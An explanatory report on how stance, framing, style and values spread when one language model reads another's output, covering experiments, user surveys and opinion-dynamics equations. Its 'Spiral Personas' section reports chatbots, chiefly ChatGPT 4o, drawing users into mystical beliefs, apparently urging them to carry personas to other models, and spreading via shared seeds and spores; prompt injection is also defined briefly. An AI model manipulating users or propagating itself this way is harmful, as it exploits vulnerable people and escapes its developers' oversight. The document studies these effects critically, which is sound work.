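# How Framings and Values Spread When One AI System Reads Another's Output

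## What can pass from one model to another, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and much of the text these models now receive comes from other models. People copy an answer from one chatbot into another to check or polish it, and companies link models so that one works on another's output. Along with information, an answer carries a slant, a tone and a set of assumptions, and these may reappear in what the next model writes.

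A civil servant must brief a minister on a plan to end home working in government offices. The civil servant asks one model for a two-page briefing, asks a second to tidy the prose, and asks a third to summarise the tidied version in one paragraph. When one model's output is given to another, the model that wrote it is the sender, the model that reads it is the receiver, and the transfer is a hop. If the first briefing and the final summary both favour home working, that lean may have passed through both hops, or the third model may have introduced it independently.

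### What the briefing carries

The purpose of passing text on is to convey facts. If the briefing gives a figure for office rents and the summary repeats it, the relay has worked as intended, but the summary can repeat a wrong figure in the same way.

Framing is the choice of emphasis, wording and assumptions through which a text presents a matter, apart from the facts it states. The same plan can be called a "return to the office" or a "ban on home working", and a briefing on it can open with empty buildings or with parents' commutes. Models are sensitive to such choices. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in their contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models,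 whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. The wording was in a user's question, not in another model's briefing, so the result shows the sensitivity that transfer between models would require but doesn't show that transfer occurs.

It also shows why stance, the position a text takes for or against something, needs separate treatment. In that experiment, the wording of the input affected the position taken in the output. A briefing that recommends nothing could therefore still lead a receiver to recommend dropping the plan.

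A receiving model can also change the framing itself. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports experiments in which older models summarised news interviews and product reviews. Most of the models changed the framing of the original in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so in 34.5%. In the interview summaries, some changes were from neutral to negative and others from negative to neutral. A slant in the minister's paragraph could therefore have started in the summary.

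Style covers vocabulary, rhythm and layout, and some of it survives rewriting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text, including texts that a different model had rewritten. The classifier could still distinguish the original models after paraphrasing and after translation into Chinese. Summarising cut its accuracy by more than 38%, but accuracy stayed well above chance. The rewriting model also adds stylistic features of its own. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" is 27.1 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 20.6 times, so a "notably" in the tidied briefing is weak evidence about the first model.

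Values are the priorities behind many stances. If the briefing consistently ranks staff autonomy above managers' control, a receiver might adopt that ranking and apply it to a question the briefing never raises, such as one about sick leave. Testing for this requires questions outside the sender's text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, and GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. However, they asked the same question before and after the debate, so the figure measures changes in stance on the debated questions, not whether any general priority changed.

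The last kind of content is unsafe framing, which makes a harmful act look acceptable. Under the heading "attendance support", the briefing might propose that managers switch on home workers' cameras without telling them. The passage could be factually accurate and take no side on the plan. A second model asked to tidy the prose might improve the wording but keep the proposal.

### Why a reply depends on the text

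A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text in its input to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The procedure does not separate a briefing the model is given to work on from the rest of the input, so the briefing can change these probabilities. Geng and colleagues write p(y | x, ∅) for the probability of answer y to question x with nothing else in the input, and p(y | x, c) for its probability after the model has also read context c. The influence of c is the difference between the two.

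Even text irrelevant to the question can make that difference large. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked eight models to make small organisational choices. In one, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Before the question, the models read a digest about industrial workshops from an invented insurer. The digest stated that it was not a recommendation for any particular workplace. Without a digest, the models took the less cautious option 43% of the time on average across such tasks. Digests describing failures lowered that rate by about 25 percentage points, and digests describing reliable performance raised it by about the same amount.

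Most systems also place a system prompt before the conversation. It contains standing instructions from the operator, and a model usually gives it more weight than ordinary messages. Developers train models to follow this priority mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction even though it came from neither the user nor the operator. A line in the briefing that orders the next model to endorse home working would be an injection, but a briefing that merely favours home working contains no instruction for the model to refuse. To test whether a clear boundary helps, Zheng and colleagues delivered their passages as the output of a software tool instead of as a user's document. Four of the five models still shifted in the expected directions.

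All of this is transfer by reading, which doesn't change the receiver's parameters, the numbers that training sets. When the civil servant closes the conversation, the briefing drops out of the input, and the next user gets the same model as before. But if the system saves the briefing, or notes on it, to a file that the model opens next week, the influence can resume. Training on another model's output does change the parameters, so it affects every later conversation. It can also pass on leanings that the text never states.

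### Carried by a person or by software

The civil servant is running a human-carried relay, in which a person chooses which answer to pass on, can cut paragraphs or correct claims, and may abandon the exercise. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 55 participants were given a model to help with an essay. Of these, 28 took less than 40% of their text from it, including 12 who chose not to generate any. But when a person pastes the first model's briefing into a chat window, it loses its label and becomes part of the user's own message, so the receiving model may treat its slant as the user's opinion. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models shift towards the politics a user professes, so this could strengthen the effect.

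In an automated pipeline, software passes one model's output to the next with no person in between. These models are often agents, which can act through tools, keep files and exchange messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. Software can keep the labels that people lose. In the tightly controlled business systems that Reid and colleagues learned of from industry, one agent typically hands the next the whole original request, so the receiver does not depend on a paraphrase. But automated pipelines are fast, so an error can pass through a chain of agents before anyone has read the first message. Agents built on the same model also tend to share blind spots, which makes the second a poor check on the first.

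A group's topology is the pattern of which models read which others' output. The three models in the example form a chain. In a star, one central model exchanges text with several others that do not read each other. In a fully connected group, every model reads all the others.

### Telling influence from likeness

If the second model also favours home working when asked for its own view after tidying the briefing, that alone is weak evidence of transfer. Researchers studying human networks have long faced the same difficulty. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two college students who become friends because both have recently had an injury, and whose weight changes for the same reason. An observer who sees only the friendship and the weight changes may conclude that one student influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily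 and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that the problem is general. Without strong assumptions, researchers cannot use observational data to separate influence from the tendency of similar people to form ties.

Spread between language models is hard to measure because the models are so alike to begin with. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared more than 70 models and found that different companies' products often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies compared time to a river, although no model had read another's reply. They also showed that part of the measured similarity comes from the shared task, just as two briefings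 on home working will resemble each other partly because they cover the same topic. Among pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a mark of convergence.

Asking the receiver what swayed it is not a reliable way to find out. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven leading models with suggestions from a user. Nine of the models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had determined the answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

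Experimenters can distinguish influence from agreement by running the receiving model again without the text. Zhou and colleagues count a text as influential if the model gives the answer the text points to, but gives it in at most one of four repeat runs with the text removed. If the answer comes back in three or four of the repeats, the model agreed with the text without depending on it. This test is far easier to run on a model than on Pat and Lee, because a model can start afresh as often as the experimenters like.

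One comparison is still too few, because models react to almost any change in their input. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. A study of transfer therefore needs a third condition, in which the receiver reads a neutral text before it answers.

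The choice of neutral text affects how much influence an opinion appears to have. On tasks that set remote against office work, Zheng and colleagues found that passages which only defined terms or described schedules raised the preference for remote work by 7.87 points, while passages on subjects such as baking raised it by 1.71. With only five tasks, the first figure could be chance. Opinions in favour of remote work moved the models by about 20 points compared with no text, and by about 12 compared with neutral text on the same topic.

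In an invented example, the second model backs home working in 30 of 100 runs when it reads nothing beforehand, in 36 after a neutral text about working arrangements, and in 48 after the first model's briefing. The total shift is 18 points. Six of them come from reading anything on the subject, and the other 12 come from the briefing's stance, provided that the neutral text matches the briefing in length and in the facts it gives. With only 100 runs for each condition, the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 14 points either way, so chance could explain it. With 400 runs for each condition, the margin falls to about 7 points.

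Judging a remedy requires the same baselines. When Zheng and colleagues told models to evaluate outside material critically, the effect of reading about failures shrank by about 37%. But the instruction also made the models more cautious when they read nothing, lowering the rate of less cautious choices from about 43% to 34%, so part of the apparent protection came from this change in the baseline.

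### Four outcomes

A sender's text can have four results relative to these baselines. The first is adoption, in which the receiver moves towards the sender's position, as in the change from 36 to 48.

A position is diluted when the receiver states it more weakly than the sender did. For example, "the plan should be dropped" in a briefing becomes "the plan raises concerns" in the tidied version and "opinions differ" in the summary. A receiver can adopt a position and dilute it at the same time, because adoption is measured against what the receiver would have written anyway and dilution against what the sender wrote. Dilution may be partly caused by a tendency in models to move text towards a neutral position. Abdulhai and colleagues report nearly 70% more neutral essays among people who relied heavily on a model to write about whether money brings happiness. Those participants chose how much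 to rely on the model, so some may have had no firm view to begin with. The researchers also had three models revise 86 student essays. All three changed the meaning in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar.

The text may also have no effect, which in the invented example would mean a result near 36. Or the receiver may move away from the sender, for example to 25, if the briefing's advocacy is crude enough to provoke a correction. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi et al., 2026) planted openly sexist decisions in groups of five agents and measured how far the others adopted them. One model followed the planted decisions and another moved against them when the agents worked in sequence. A third model, Gemma-4-12B, changed many of its decisions but in no overall direction, so an average would have shown no effect.

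## Surveys and case reports of people carrying text between models

People can carry text between chatbots only if they use more than one, and many do. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 49% use chatbots. ChatGPT was the most used (44%), followed by Google's Gemini (24%), Microsoft's Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%). These shares add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user has used about 2.4 of these services.

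The average doesn't show how many people use more than one service, because a small group that uses everything could produce much of the overlap. But the shares imply that, rounding aside, at least 19% of adults have used more than one, which is about two in five chatbot users. Suppose that 19% of adults use both ChatGPT and Gemini, and that this group includes everyone on the five smaller services. The group then accounts for 86 of the 116 points, and the other chatbot users, who make up 30% of adults, account for the remaining 30 with one service each. With a smaller group, the total would fall short of 116. The true figure could be much higher than 19%. Overlap is clearest among young adults. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares add up to 148% for people aged 18 to 29 and to 55% for those aged 65 and over.

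Pew asked which chatbots people ever use, so an occasional visit to a second service counts the same as daily use. In *LLMartini*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a smaller survey about using several models concurrently, which they ran before building a tool to combine the output of several models. Of the 383 people who gave valid answers, 93% reported using two or more models. Respondents had a mean age of 24, and 72% used a model more than five times a day. Shi and colleagues don't state how they recruited them, so the 93% can't be generalized to all chatbot users. They also overstate the result in their introduction, where they describe the 93% as people who "actively compare outputs across different models", although the reported answers concern only how many models people use.

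### Pasting, switching and comparing

*One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at what happens to a second model's answer. Pyo and colleagues asked ten people in their twenties to log each use of a chatbot for four days, which produced 129 entries, and then interviewed each of them for about half an hour. Six were graduate students, two were software developers, one was a designer and one was a wildlife photographer. The study admitted only people who regularly used at least two services and had already combined them on their own projects, so it can describe such habits but can't show how common they are.

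All ten had a primary model for frequent tasks and secondary ones for the rest. Four used the same favourite at work and in private life, often because it already had context about them. Three used their primary model for professional tasks and saw little use for it in personal ones. The last three had one favourite for work and another for private life. One of these, a computer science student, sent casual questions to Gemini's quick mode but used GPT-5.2 for work, because fixing a cheaper model's errors took too long. First impressions, other people's recommendations and price affected how they ranked the models. A design student who had once found ChatGPT showy and Claude calm still trusted Claude most for writing.

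The ranking helps determine which model writes first and which one reads. One developer brainstormed an essay with ChatGPT and then gave it to Claude for polishing. The design student pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT and asked, "Claude thinks this, what do you think?", hoping the two would debate and reach a compromise. The designer pasted ChatGPT's output into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. She regarded this as a three-stage check. But text passed between the models twice, and the final check was done by ChatGPT, which had made the original claim. Asking for supporting evidence also encourages Gemini to leave out evidence against the claim.

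Other habits don't pass text between models. Three participants chose a model based on the difficulty of the task. When people put one question to two models and compare the answers themselves, neither model sees the other's answer. One participant, however, had Gemini's slower thinking mode work out an argument and then switched to its fast mode to change a word. If the two modes run on different models, the second may read what the first wrote without anyone pasting anything. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model that continues another model's conversation takes on that model's style.

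Shi and colleagues gave 19 people a website that showed the answers of four models together, and studied a week of use. People consulted 3.26 models per request on average. They mostly browsed and compared the answers, and often assembled a final text from several. Comparing and combining answers by hand exposes no model to another's words, but the website also had a "Cite" button that added chosen answers to the context for the next question. If the user chose none, the first model's answer became the context by default, so the other models could be reading it without the user having chosen this.

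The finished tool could also merge several answers into one automatically. Some of the 18 people who tested it used the merged text as context for their next question. Some also took agreement between models as a sign that a passage was reliable. Agreement is a weak check, because models often give the same answer even when they have never read each other's output.

### What a deployed model does with a user's values and words

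In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how a model treats the values in what people send it. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which a reply called for judgement as well as facts. Claude models then labelled the values users stated, the values the replies expressed, and how each reply treated the user's values. The value labels were short phrases such as "authenticity" or "harm prevention".

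Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of these conversations, reframed them in 6.6%, resisted them in 5.4% and acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%. The rest contained no clear user values, and excluding them raises the share of support to about two thirds. Reframing, in which Claude accepted a concern but steered towards another way of seeing it, was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. For example, a user might stress self-improvement and Claude would respond with emotional validation. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as rule-breaking or moral nihilism.

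Huang and colleagues use "mirroring" to mean that Claude expresses the same value as the user. Among conversations in which the user displayed a value, Claude mirrored it in 20.1% of those where it was supportive, 15.3% of those where it reframed, and only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Claude can apparently adopt a person's priorities even while disputing how they see the matter.

Mirroring alone doesn't show transfer. Huang and colleagues observed conversations but did not rerun them without the stated value, and a reply about marketing copy may express "authenticity" even when the user hasn't. Their categories also don't distinguish a user's own values from those in pasted text. Still, the resistance was concentrated on requests that probably broke Anthropic's usage rules, so a briefing with an ordinary political or managerial lean would probably meet little of it.

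Models also take up the wording they receive. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed real conversations in eight languages with ChatGPT, when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The score is the probability that one party uses a word when the other has just used it, minus its overall probability of using the word. If a model writes "budget" in 30% of its replies, but in 70% of its replies to messages that contain the word, the score is 0.4. For common nouns in English, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. People talking to each other scored between 0.10 and 0.13, so users took up ChatGPT's nouns at about the rate they would take up another person's. ChatGPT's score may be high partly because an answer usually has to name what the question was about. Even so, a pasted text seems likely to affect the second model's vocabulary more than that of the person carrying it.

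### Whether it matters who wrote the text

The design student who wrote "Claude thinks this" told ChatGPT where the text came from. Two experiments tested the effect of such a label and had different results.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 short opinion statements on 24 topics, including lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, with no source and under each of nine source labels. Naming an AI system as the source made little difference on average, but average agreement with unlabelled statements was already above 90%, which left little room for a rise. Nationality mattered more. Under the label "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.18% overall and 24.43% on international politics.

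A model's name could still affect agreement when the name implied a position. DeepSeek Reasoner, developed by a Chinese company, gave 50% agreement to an unlabelled statement by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwan's independence. When Germani and Spitale told DeepSeek Reasoner that it had written the statement itself, its agreement dropped to 0%, and its explanation was that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

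In judgements of style, the label "AI" had a much larger effect. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used thirty passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau tells the same story in many different ways. They had GPT-4 write a rival version of each passage, then asked thirteen models which of the two better fitted the required style. The models picked GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped. The gap between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 among 556 human judges. In a larger round, in which 14 models served as both writers and judges, the gap was 25.8 points.

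Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast. Haverals and Martin made models choose between two passages that they otherwise rated about equally, so a modest preference for human work could decide many of the choices. Germani and Spitale had models rate one statement at a time, and the models agreed with most of the statements. Neither experiment measured whether the judged text influenced what the model wrote next. A model could rate the style of an AI's text lower and still repeat its argument, so there is no good reason yet to expect a label to prevent transfer.

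### The missing experiment

A direct test of how people spread a stance by carrying text between models would let them copy whatever they chose from an answer with a known stance into a second model, then compare the second model's output with runs that lacked the copied text. There seems to be no published study of this kind, and the nearest equivalent does not have a person choosing what to copy.

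In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They asked it to write an argument for that stance. In a separate call, they gave the same model only the proposition and the argument, and asked it to name the stance. They repeated this 100 times for each of 112 propositions. Guessing would recover the original stance 20% of the time. With the standard prompts, none of the nine models they tested recovered it more than 70% of the time.

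Most of the errors turned a moderate stance into an extreme one, made a neutral text partisan, or reversed a stance. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" in 99.6% of trials but plain "agree" in only 14.7%. On the proposition that "the use of AI should be abandoned", it sometimes turned agreement into disagreement. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work against the intended stance and let it reason more, its overall recovery rate rose from 59.3% to 77.5%.

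The second call only reported the text's stance, so the experiment shows how well a position survives being written up and read, not whether the reader adopts it. This still matters to people who paste text between models. A civil servant who mildly favours home working and has a model draft the case may give the next model a text that reads as strongly in favour. The second model would then be responding to a position the civil servant never held. A small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggested that both the writing and the reading contribute to the drift.

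### Spiral Personas

The fullest description of users carrying text between models in everyday life is Adele Lopez's long post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez reports reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of public accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, to find out what was happening to people whom chatbots had drawn into strange beliefs. Again and again, a user would say that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a character interested in mysticism and its own consciousness, and would soon be posting little except that character's writings. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas because spirals were a favourite theme.

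Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. The great majority began with ChatGPT 4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Lopez thinks the most likely cause of the rise is an update to that model on 27 March. A feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats may have contributed, although OpenAI officially released it on 10 April, slightly too late to explain the rise.

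Two kinds of text could carry a persona into other conversations. A seed is a short prompt that people share online to bring out a Spiral Persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a set of notes defining one persona, so that a user can restore it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also let two personas talk by pasting each one's messages into the other's chat. These messages had elaborate openings and sign-offs, which Lopez believes partly served to show the user what to copy. Many users also published long manifestos, hoping that future models would train on them, which would be transfer through training rather than reading.

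Lopez claims that 4o started most of the personas but that most large models could sustain one. According to Lopez, users fairly often moved a persona to another model, and the chatbot often seemed to have suggested the move. The post illustrates this with screenshots but doesn't count the moves or compare what the second model wrote with what it would have written otherwise.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5. About half the time they produced personas with "the right sort of vibe", even though users complained that this model was less receptive than 4o. That figure is very rough, because it comes from a few prompts and a single judge who knew what to look for. There was also no control. Most seeds more or less describe the character they are meant to produce, so a model that plays it may simply be following instructions. To test whether a seed's wording has any further effect, someone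 would have to compare it with a plain request for a mystical character.

The way Lopez found cases also limits what they can show, because people who pasted a seed, got an ordinary answer and lost interest had no reason to post about it. There is no denominator for calculating a rate. A thousand accounts would be one in 190,000 of the people using ChatGPT each day, which Lopez puts at about 190 million, but an unknown number of other users may have kept their personas private.

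Many of the users wanted this result. Lopez writes that a Spiral Persona is relatively easy to get from almost any model for a user who tries, and that 4o was practically the only model to produce them spontaneously. One commenter argued that the post neglects what users believe, since people who think they are hearing from a new kind of sentient being in trouble have an ordinary, even generous, reason to spread its messages. Lopez replied that users' good motives don't make the relationship any less parasitic. Users with such motives also choose the text and the model, and can keep trying until the persona appears, so a successful transfer between models is weak evidence of how easily the text would work on its own.

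It is also hard to tell whether personas copied a theme from each other or developed it independently. Lopez thinks the major themes arose independently in most cases, because users were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts. If 4o tends towards spirals and recursion with anyone who leads it into mysticism, thousands of similar personas could appear without any text passing between them. Lopez leaves open whether the word "ache", which many personas used for the lack of continuity between chats, spread by copying. A similar "viral persona" has since appeared in experiments, where researchers control what each model reads. On a social network of AI agents, the agents can copy from each other without a human carrying the text.

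Common origin is a poor explanation for the effect of spores. If a user gives another model a file with one persona's name, history and private symbols, and the model then writes as that persona, the details must have come from the file. This is the best-supported case of transfer in Lopez's account, but also the least surprising, because chatbots routinely play characters that users describe.

### The parasite comparison and its predictions

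A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, asks what would follow if Lopez's comparison with parasites were right. It argues that a pattern of ideas and text is being copied, and that the persona is only a symptom of it, so a kind and sincere persona could belong to a harmful pattern. The pattern's harmfulness should depend on how it spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship needs a user who continues to function. One that spreads through public posts needs the user to function only long enough to post, and one that passes directly between models doesn't depend on the user's condition.

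The essay draws four predictions from this:

- Within about a year, distinct variants should develop for different routes, such as Reddit, Discord or long private relationships.
- Features that help a persona spread, such as a wish for continuity, advocacy of AI rights and the sharing of seeds, should persist from model to model. Decorative ones such as spirals and alchemical symbols should drift.
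- If AI companies try to suppress the personas, versions that evade the countermeasures should appear within months.
- Cases should divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between.

According to the essay's first prediction, if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter observed that new cases at scale seemed to have ended when 4o was withdrawn. This is a partial test of whether the pattern depended on that model, since a pattern that could occur equally well in any large model should have survived the loss of one. The commenter argued that training had rewarded 4o for vaguely spiritual text because some users responded to it, and that the spores and the conversations between AIs were superficial. Another commenter objected that training produces these behaviours, not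 natural selection, and that copying a model's parameters introduces no mutations for selection to work on. This objection applies better to models than to seeds, which people do write, test and pass on. But people who test their prompts are designing them, and a third commenter pointed out that deliberate design can improve a message without selection.

The decline after 4o isn't a clean test either. Lopez noticed the phenomenon declining in August 2025, when OpenAI retired the model for a few days, but also found new cases that seemed to have started after that. Fewer new personas from 4o would also mean fewer users writing seeds and bringing personas to other models, whatever those models could sustain. The timing best fits a limited role for copying, in which 4o's built-in leaning started most of the personas and users then carried some of them to models that would rarely have produced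 one unasked.

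## Mathematical models of how opinions and messages spread

When some personas arise from built-in leanings and others spread by copying, an observer sees only the mixture. Mathematical models can help separate the two processes by predicting what each would produce alone. In the models most relevant to text passing between AI systems, agents average the opinions they read, rewrite the previous agent's text in a chain, follow the majority of a group, or catch a message as people catch an infection. Sociologists, statisticians and physicists developed most of this mathematics to describe people and magnets, so only experiments can show how well it describes language models.

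The agents in the equations can be people or language models. In the averaging and chain models, an opinion is a number from 0 (fully against home working) to 1 (fully in favour).

### Averaging

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the averaging model to John French, who proposed in 1956 that each agent moves to the mean of the opinions it can see, including its own. Morris DeGroot, who wanted a procedure for combining experts' probability estimates, generalised it in 1974 to allow unequal weights:

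x_i(k+1) = w_i1 x_1(k) + w_i2 x_2(k) + … + w_in x_n(k)

Here x_i(k) is agent i's opinion after k rounds, and w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three agents stand in a line. The middle one reads both of the others, and the outer two read only the middle one. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with the mean of its own and those it reads. If they start at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, they reach 0.55, 0.50 and 0.65 after one round and eventually all settle at 0.56, above the starting mean of 0.50. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that, in this arrangement, the middle agent's starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the final opinion and the others have 2/7 each, so the middle agent has more influence purely because of its position.

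Agents reach agreement if each gives its own opinion some weight and at least one agent's influence reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. If two agents copy each other completely, they swap opinions forever. One agent that never changes its opinion, and whose influence reaches everyone, eventually brings the whole group to that opinion, however large the group is.

Averaging can never take an opinion outside the range of the starting ones, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers in it. After one round, every opinion in the example is therefore between 0.2 and 0.9, and it stays there because each later round averages numbers already in that range. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes the equivalent limit for opinions made up of several numbers, and notes that people's decisions in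 experiments on dividing resources typically stayed within it.

### Stubbornness and built-in leanings

Real groups often keep disagreeing, which simple averaging rarely allows. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, dealt with this by letting the conditions that formed an agent's first opinion continue to act on it. In the usual version of their model, the agent's starting opinion keeps pulling it back:

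x_i(k+1) = λ_i [w_i1 x_1(k) + … + w_in x_n(k)] + (1 − λ_i) x_i(0)

λ_i is the agent's susceptibility to influence. If it is 1, the equation reduces to DeGroot's, and if it is 0, the agent keeps its starting opinion. Suppose two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8, give equal weight to both opinions, and have a susceptibility of 0.5. They settle at 0.35 and 0.65, so discussion halves their disagreement. Friedkin and Johnsen argued that conformity and lasting conflict can therefore come from the same process. Opinions still stay within the range of the starting opinions, because the equation only adds the agent's own starting opinion to the average.

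The limit disappears if the pull comes from somewhere else. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, added a built-in leaning b, which all copies of a language model share on a given topic:

x_i(k+1) = λ_avg [w_i1 x_1(k) + … + w_in x_n(k)] + λ_0 x_i(0) + λ_b b

The three λ weights add up to 1. Suppose every agent starts at 0.6, the leaning is 0.9 with a weight of 0.3, and the starting opinions have a weight of 0. The agents move to 0.69 after one round and 0.75 after two, and they continue towards 0.9 although none of them began above 0.6. If the starting opinions instead have a weight of 0.1, the agents settle at about 0.83. A built-in leaning works like an extra agent that everyone reads and that never changes its opinion, so opinions stay within the range spanned by the starting opinions and the leaning.

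Researchers can therefore test the model by starting a group within a narrow range and checking whether it leaves that range by more than measurement error. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), one group's confidence in the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every starting value. Such effects were clear in only one of the three language models tested.

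If a group's opinion moves outside the range of its members' starting views, simple averaging can't be the cause, but this doesn't prove a built-in leaning. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) describes human groups that reach a consensus more extreme than most or even all of their members' original views. Sharing arguments could have this effect. Three agents might each mildly favour home working for a different reason, then favour it more strongly after reading the other two reasons. Starting groups on both sides of the question would help distinguish these explanations. With a shared leaning of 0.9, groups that start at 0.4 and 0.6 should both move up. If agents are instead pooling arguments for the side they already prefer, the group that starts at 0.4 should move down.

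Averaging also leaves out language, because the agents exchange exact numbers. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured what happens when the numbers pass through text. They stored each agent's opinion outside the language model and updated it with a rule close to averaging. A language model turned the number into a comment, then the same language model, in a separate role, turned the comment back into a number. The topic was an invented policy, chosen so that the language models would have no strong view of it. From a starting mean of 0.50, groups using GPT-5.4 settled at 0.50, but small errors in one direction accumulated in groups using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which settled at 0.15, and in those using Llama 4 Scout, which settled at 0.01.

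A leaning estimated from a discussion may therefore partly reflect how agents write and read rather than what they favour. Probine and colleagues' leaning term cut errors in predicting a group's mean opinion by up to 88%, but they say the term may likewise combine the effects of training, prompts, typical language on the topic and the method used to score opinions.

### Chains

In iterated learning, each agent in a chain has to infer something from the previous agent's text before writing its own. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) cites theoretical work by Griffiths and Kalish, which predicts that such a chain drifts away from the original evidence and towards what its learners already expect.

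This can happen even if every reader interprets the text sensibly. Suppose that each reader expects 80% of briefings on home working to come from supporters, and that a briefing conveys its writer's side correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 briefings, the reader expects 26 to seem opposed, 8 of them from supporters and 18 from opponents. A briefing that seems opposed therefore has a 31% chance of coming from a supporter. The other 74 seem supportive, and 72 of them, or 97%, come from supporters.

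Now suppose that an opponent writes the first briefing, and each reader takes a side with these probabilities and then writes a new briefing for that side. The first reader supports home working 37% of the time, the second 57% and the fifth 77%. The figure approaches 80%, which is what the readers expected before they read anything. If each reader always took the more likely side, the figure would approach 50% instead. In both cases the chain eventually loses all information about the first writer.

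A simpler equation treats stance as a number and gives the receiver a built-in leaning a:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)a

The sender's text has stance x, the receiver's has stance x′, and λ is the share of the sender's stance that survives one hop. After n hops, the original stance has weight λⁿ and the readers' own leaning has the rest. With λ = 0.7, the original has a weight of 0.49 after two hops and 0.17 after five. A briefing that starts at 0 and passes through five readers with a leaning of 0.8 would move to 0.24, 0.41, 0.53, 0.61 and 0.67. The leaning is an attractor, which means that repeated rewriting moves a text towards it wherever the text started.

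The equation predicts that chains starting from opposite briefings will end at the same stance, and that the gap between them will shrink by the same proportion at each hop. With λ = 0.7, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. If the gap levels off above zero, something in the original briefings, perhaps a fact that every rewrite keeps, is still affecting the stance.

Different language models may have different leanings. Suppose a civil servant passes a text back and forth between a model with a leaning of 0 and one with a leaning of 1, again with λ = 0.7. The text settles into a cycle, at about 0.41 after the first model rewrites it and 0.59 after the second does. If y is the stance after the second model's rewrite, the first model turns it into 0.7y and the second turns that into 0.49y + 0.3. In a steady cycle this must equal y, so y is 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. The text stays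 between the two leanings, but it ends somewhat closer to that of whichever model handled it last.
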